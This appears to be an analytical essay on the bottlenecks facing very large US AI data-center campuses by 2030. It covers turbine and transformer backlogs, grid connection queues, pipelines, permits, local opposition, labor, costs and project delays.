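Three companies make most of the world's large gas turbines, and all three have long order books. In July 2026, GE Vernova (2026) reported 116 GW under contract and expected at least 125 GW by the end of the year. It would then be mostly sold out through 2030, with more than half of its 2031 production also sold. Six months earlier, it had been sold out only through 2028, according to Bloomberg Government's *GE Vernova and Trump Team in Talks on Making More Gas Turbines* (2026).

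GE Vernova is also raising its output. It reached a rate of 20 GW a year by July, and it plans 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030. If output grows steadily between those dates, the company will make about this much from July 2026 to the end of 2030:

- 10 + 22 + 24 + 27 + 30 = 113 GW

The contracts it held in July would therefore keep its factories busy until the end of 2030, even with the expansion.

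Its competitors also have large backlogs. Jaffe (2026) gives 69 GW for Siemens Energy and 35 GW for Mitsubishi's large turbines. In spring 2026, Siemens Energy still had slots for 2029 and 2030, but an executive told S&P Global that they were filling very quickly.

A combined-cycle plant takes about two years to build, and the turbines have to arrive well before construction ends. A plant opening in December 2030 would probably need them by about late 2029. A developer ordering now would have to get one of the last slots at Siemens Energy or Mitsubishi, or take over another customer's place at GE Vernova. Places at GE Vernova may open up, because 63 GW of its 116 GW were slot reservations, not yet firm orders, and a customer that can't get a site or a loan may give its reservation up.

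Only about 20% of the contracted capacity, or 23 GW, is for data centers, and the rest is for what GE Vernova calls traditional customers. The 20% figure probably understates the share that will power AI, because a utility that buys turbines to serve a data center, as Entergy is doing for Meta, presumably counts as a traditional customer.

The turbine shortage affects small sites as much as large ones. Five off-grid 1 GW sites using 250 MW turbines would need 25 turbines in total for each site to keep running if one of its turbines failed. A single 5 GW site could meet the same standard with 21, though in practice its operator would want more than one spare.

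Smaller turbines are a substitute, but their backlogs are growing too. In the second quarter of 2026, customers ordered 61 aeroderivative turbines, which are based on jet engines, from GE Vernova, and the company shipped 16. In December 2025, GE Vernova (2025) planned to add 2 GW of production at its factory in Belfort, France, mainly of an older 90 MW model that it recommends as bridge power. These turbines are reliable but less efficient, and a 5 GW campus would need 56 of them before spares, or two and a half times the added production. Fuel cells don't depend on turbine makers, but the 900 MW that SemiAnalysis says Google plans to install in Wyoming would cover less than half of a 2 GW campus.

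### Transformers and switchgear

A campus also needs transformers, which lower the voltage of the incoming power, and switchgear, which cuts off a faulty circuit before the fault spreads. Manufacturers seldom publish delivery times for these, but their order books give a rough idea. Phillips (2026), in *GE Vernova Beats, Raises Guidance and Buys Trench Group*, puts the equipment backlog of GE Vernova's grid division at $42.2 billion in October, up 60% in a year, and its quarterly revenue at $3.9 billion:

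- $42.2 billion ÷ $3.9 billion a quarter ≈ 11 quarters, or 2.7 years

This is only an approximation, because the backlog includes large projects that customers want spread over several years and the revenue includes some services. The estimate is a little longer than the two-year wait for transformers that Epoch AI cited in 2024, and the grid division's orders were still running at 1.7 times its revenue this summer. A developer who allows six months for installation and testing would have to order by about autumn 2027 at this rate, or by mid-2028 if two years is enough.

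Factories are expanding more slowly than orders. GE Vernova plans to ship 10,500 units of one common type of switchgear this year, up from 9,000 in 2025. Its grid division took over $5 billion of data center orders in the first half of 2026, more than double the total for all of 2025. The company is relieving some of the pressure by using its factories around the world to fill $800 million of US transformer orders. Its $9 billion purchase of Trench Group, a maker of high-voltage equipment, won't close until late 2027 and transfers existing factories to a new owner rather than adding new ones.

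Five small sites need about as much of this equipment as one large site. The large site may need higher-voltage equipment, which fewer factories can supply, but a well-funded developer can deal with that by ordering early.

### Rules for connecting to the grid

Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) describes the queue for new power plants. The grid operator first simulates the plant's effect on the network at peak demand and estimates the cost of any upgrades. The developer then decides whether to go on to a second study and then a connection agreement. For agreements signed in 2023, the median time from request to agreement was 34 months. The upgrades are built after that, bringing the total to 55 months. A plant that applied today and waited that long would connect in July 2031.

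Operators mostly handle requests in the order they arrive, and filing one costs little, so developers file many requests for projects they never intend to build. Developers have withdrawn 72% of the requests submitted since 2000. A withdrawal can delay the projects behind it in the queue, because the operator may have to redo studies that assumed the abandoned project would pay for an upgrade.

Data centers wait in a separate but similar queue. In October 2025, developers in Texas were asking to connect 143.5 GW of data centers to a grid whose record demand from all customers was 85.9 GW. McKinsey's *Powering AI* calculates that requests from large customers nationwide total nine times the new data center demand it forecasts by 2030. Contracted and high-confidence projects alone total about twice that demand. These queues are a poor guide to how much will be built, but grid operators still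 have to work through them to reach the serious projects.

The grid's record of connecting data centers is a better guide. *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026), from the energy research firm BloombergNEF, estimates that the US grid has never connected more than 10 GW of data center demand in one year. A 5 GW campus connected in a single year would equal half that record at one site. Spread over three years, it would still equal a sixth of the record each year, all from one utility.

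The rules for connecting power plants and large loads to the grid are changing, mostly in ways that help. Three of the largest grid operators, PJM, MISO and SPP, have proposed fast tracks for the power plants that are most viable or most needed. The main Texas operator already lets new plants connect before grid upgrades are finished, provided they switch off when lines are overloaded, and its queue moves faster than any other. In October 2025, the US energy secretary asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to consider national rules for connecting loads above 20 MW. Such rules could shorten the connection studies but not the construction that follows.

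A data center can make a similar bargain by agreeing to use less power when demand peaks. Epoch AI reports that this typically means large cuts during 1 to 5% of the year, in return for power that wouldn't otherwise have been available. A lot of power is available this way. CFR's *America May Not Need a Massive Energy Build-Out* describes a Duke University study arguing that the US system already has the capacity to add a massive number of data centers. Current rules do little to reward data centers for cutting back. CSIS's *Power Access for AI* points out that connection studies assume every customer draws full power at once, which raises the cost of upgrades, and that no framework exists for paying large customers to reduce their use.

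This helps a collection of small sites more than it helps one large site, because the spare capacity is scattered across the country and a campus can use only what its own lines can carry. The University of Houston notes that utilities are increasingly asking the largest customers to bring their own power plants or firm supply contracts before they connect. A 5 GW campus facing that requirement would have to join the queue for turbines.

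### Transmission lines and gas pipelines

A site's size matters most for transmission lines and pipelines. Five developers who each want 1 GW can look for five substations with spare capacity, but a developer who wants 5 GW at one site will hardly ever find one with enough, and so has to build new lines or pipelines.

A long transmission line takes about ten years in the United States, so one that isn't already well advanced won't be ready by 2030. Shorter lines can take much less time if the state cooperates. AEP Ohio, for example, expects to build its 50-mile line near Piketon in about two years once it has approval. If approval takes a year, a developer would have to apply by the end of 2027 to finish a similar line by the end of 2030.

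Wind and solar farms increase the need for transmission lines. *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers on US Energy* (Rhodium Group, 2026) projects that most of the generators due by 2030 will be clean, and that their output will cover all the growth in US electricity demand until then. But wind and solar farms cover a lot of land, so a 5 GW campus would have to collect their output over long distances.

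An on-site gas plant needs a pipeline instead of a transmission line. The 33-mile pipeline proposed for PORTS-Pike appeared in permit records in October 2026, and the plant it would feed is due to start in the third quarter of 2028, so its developers are allowing about two years. At that pace, a similar pipeline would have to be started by the end of 2028 to supply a site by the end of 2030. Longer pipelines can take far more time. The 303-mile Mountain Valley Pipeline in Virginia and West Virginia won federal approval in 2017 and opened in 2024, after years of lawsuits.

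The National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI* attributes problems like these to energy policies that date from a period of little or no growth. That may be right, but a new law would make a difference by 2030 only if it passed, survived court challenges and sped up an actual project within about two years. Developers avoid the problem by choosing land near a large existing pipeline or a former power station, but the number of places with enough gas and land is limited.

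### Permits and local consent

Epoch AI points out that the developer of a single large campus needs regulatory approval in only one place, rather than in five for five smaller sites. That approval is harder to get, however, because all the pollution comes from one site. Under the federal Clean Air Act, a facility that emits more than 100 tons of pollutants a year needs a major permit, and gigawatt-scale diesel generators could reach that limit within hours.

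Getting permission, land and power takes longer than construction. In BloombergNEF's data, the largest cloud companies take 5.3 years to develop a data center, including three years before construction starts. Other developers take 8.4 years, including 5.7 before construction. To finish in December 2030, a typical large cloud company would have had to begin by September 2025, and a typical developer in the other group by the summer of 2022. Construction takes 2.3 to 2.7 years, so both would have to break ground by 2028.

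These times are getting shorter, and the fastest projects easily beat them. Epoch AI (2025) found that developers can build gigawatt-scale data centers in two years or less. But they have to persuade local people first, and that has become harder. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures to restrict data centers, by CNBC's count. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* reported that voters sided against the data centers almost every time. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*. Opponents cited electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

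Opposition and lawsuits have already held up the 9 GW Stratos campus in Utah, which could raise local temperatures by a few degrees, according to Kiplinger. Its backers have started a publicity campaign to answer claims they consider unfair. Kiplinger adds that many other very large data centers face fewer obstacles and are on track to be completed.

Local opposition is a greater risk to a single campus than to several small ones, because one vote or lawsuit can stop all of it. It matters less to a forecast of the largest site, since only one of the candidates has to succeed. If opponents had a 40% chance of stopping each of three 5 GW campuses, and the outcomes were independent, the chance of stopping all three would be about 6%. But the outcomes may not be independent, because a state moratorium or a national campaign about electricity bills could affect several campuses at once. Carnegie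 Endowment (2026) lists political opposition, grid capacity and permitting rules among the constraints that are tightening in the United States, and notes that Gulf states are offering energy and capital to developers.

### Construction workers

The Abilene campus had about 3,000 workers on site in July 2025 for a planned 1.2 GW, or 2,500 per gigawatt. At that rate, building 5 GW at once would take 12,500 workers, not counting those building the power plants.

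That is a tiny share of the country's 8 million construction workers and 800,000 electricians. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* (2025) argues that big salary offers and moves from other kinds of construction should ease the shortage, at least for the next few years. This is convincing for the country as a whole, but less so for a rural county, where nearly all the electricians would have to come from elsewhere and find somewhere to live.

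Building in phases reduces the number of workers a campus needs at once, since the same crews can move from one building to the next, but it slows construction. Labor therefore limits how many gigawatts a campus can add each year more than it limits the final size.

### The cost of a gigawatt

Most estimates of the cost of a completed AI data center are between $34 billion and $43 billion per gigawatt of IT power, but the Ohio figures are much higher.

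| Data center | Cost including chips | IT power | Cost per GW of IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's general estimate | – | – | $38 billion |
| Stargate Abilene | $32 billion | 0.86 GW | $37 billion |
| Stargate New Mexico | about $60 billion | 1.75 GW | $34 billion |
| Stargate Shackelford, Texas | about $60 billion | 1.4 GW | $43 billion |
| PORTS-Pike, first nine buildings | $230 to $280 billion | 4.25 GW | $54 to $66 billion |

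The Abilene figure is based on 1.2 GW of facility power, converted to IT power at a peak PUE of 1.4. PORTS-Pike is probably more expensive because it will use chips that are several years newer, which should cost more per watt but do more computing.

5 GW of IT power would cost $190 billion at Epoch AI's rate and $270 to $330 billion at the Ohio rate. Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* used a figure of $100 billion over five years, which it calculated would take half to two-thirds of any one technology giant's capital spending at the time. The cost now looks about two to three times as high, but budgets have grown too. Spread over four years, $190 billion is about $48 billion a year, or 13% of the $371 billion that the largest cloud companies together planned to invest in 2025.

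Developers don't need all of Epoch AI's $38 billion per gigawatt at the start. About $26 billion of it is for servers and networking, which the owner can buy as each building nears completion. The remaining $12 billion has to be available when construction begins, so a developer would need to arrange loans for the buildings by about 2028.

Five separate 1 GW sites would cost roughly as much as one 5 GW site, and perhaps more, but the single site is riskier for lenders. They depend on one grid connection, one county and often one tenant, which is a reason to finance the campus building by building. International events could also affect funding. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably wouldn't derail AI data center construction, but could slow it and disrupt investment from the Gulf.

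### How often projects slip

There is far more data on announced data centers than on delayed or cancelled ones. The best small sample is probably the five campuses that Epoch AI expected to pass 1 GW of facility power during 2026. Three did so at most two to four months late, and by late November the other two were already six and eight months behind.

Five sites are too few for a reliable average, and all were already under construction, so projects at an earlier stage should do worse. At Goodnight, a Texas campus, the developer Crusoe scaled back its plans from seven buildings to as few as three or four, according to Epoch AI. Uptime Institute also includes early proposals and expects companies to use only about a quarter of the planned power, but this is a forecast rather than a count.

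BloombergNEF looked for warning signs in the 150 largest projects announced in the United States. Companies that have never built a data center are developing 52 of the top 100, with a combined 87 GW. Experienced developers are also taking on much larger projects relative to their past work. In late 2025, the median project in the top 100 was 8.7 times the size of the largest its developer had previously completed, up from 2.1 times in early 2015. The firm thinks this may not lead to cancellations but makes problems more likely, although the risk has historically fallen once construction begins.

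On that evidence, a half-year delay is normal for a large campus under construction, and forecasts should discount plans without permits or power much more heavily. PORTS-Pike would have to add 1.8 GW a year, so each six months of delay would lower its capacity at the end of 2030 by 0.9 GW.

### Why a higher national forecast doesn't imply a larger site

Forecasts for the whole country have risen quickly despite these constraints. In July 2026, BloombergNEF forecast 118 GW of data centers in the United States in 2030, 52% more than the roughly 78 GW it forecast in December 2025. The estimate rose mainly because developers announced another 101 GW of projects between the two forecasts.

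The 52% increase does not justify raising a 5 GW estimate for the largest campus to 7.6 GW, because the extra 40 GW could consist of eight 5 GW campuses or forty 1 GW ones. BloombergNEF's figures seem closer to the second case, since the 52 projects by first-time builders average 1.7 GW each. The total also covers every kind of data center, and AI accounts for only somewhat more than half of it.

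More construction elsewhere could make the largest campus smaller, because forty additional gigawatt sites would compete with it for turbines, transformers and electricians. But a boom also produces more attempts at a very large campus, and only one has to succeed to set the record. The higher forecast is therefore a modest reason to expect a larger site, mainly because it suggests that funding and demand will remain strong.

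### The dispute over whether power is the limit

Epoch AI's December 2025 newsletter, *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?*, argues that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. *The real bottleneck*, by the blogger fullmetalresearcher, draws on Epoch AI's work to give three reasons why the US power system is more flexible than the gloomiest forecasts suggest. Companies can build gas plants faster, they can add a lot of solar power quickly, and those that spend enormous sums on chips will pay extra for reliable electricity.

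The third reason is the strongest. Even at the high price Japan is due to pay for the Ohio gas plants, power adds little to the cost of a data center:

- 1.4 GW of facility power × $3.6 billion per GW ≈ $5 billion
- $5 billion ÷ $38 billion ≈ 13%

If the price of power plants doubled again, a gigawatt of AI computing would cost only 13% more. Few developers would leave chips idle to save that much. High prices are also encouraging more supply. GE Vernova plans to raise its turbine output by half between 2026 and 2030, funding the expansion with customers' down payments.

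Works in Progress offers the best reply, blaming slow grid connections rather than a lack of electricity. The connection queue runs in order of arrival, so developers can't pay to move a project forward. Works in Progress proposes auctioning places in a fast track, so that the projects with the most to gain could outbid the others. It also considers off-grid plants a temporary solution, because grid power is more reliable and usually cheaper.

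Other forecasts partly support the reply. Rhodium Group finds that higher demand from data centers would add very little generating capacity to the grid by 2030, because of connection backlogs and a shortage of turbines. Its results change only later in the 2030s. BloombergNEF expects energy constraints to keep US data centers 63 GW below what chip sales would imply by 2033. Even this lower forecast requires 48 GW of on-site gas plants by 2035, unless the grid starts connecting more than 10 GW of data centers a year. Developers have announced 124 GW of such plants, but only 56% of that capacity has a target date.

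Epoch AI is probably right about the country as a whole. In a national shortage, a developer who can't get power in Virginia can build in Texas, use batteries or accept a smaller site. The developer of a single 5 GW campus has far fewer alternatives, and can pay double for electricity and still have to wait for the only pipeline or power line that reaches the site. Money helps most when the developer spends it early, on turbine slots, land beside a large pipeline and a power contract. Very few companies have all three for a campus above 2 GW.
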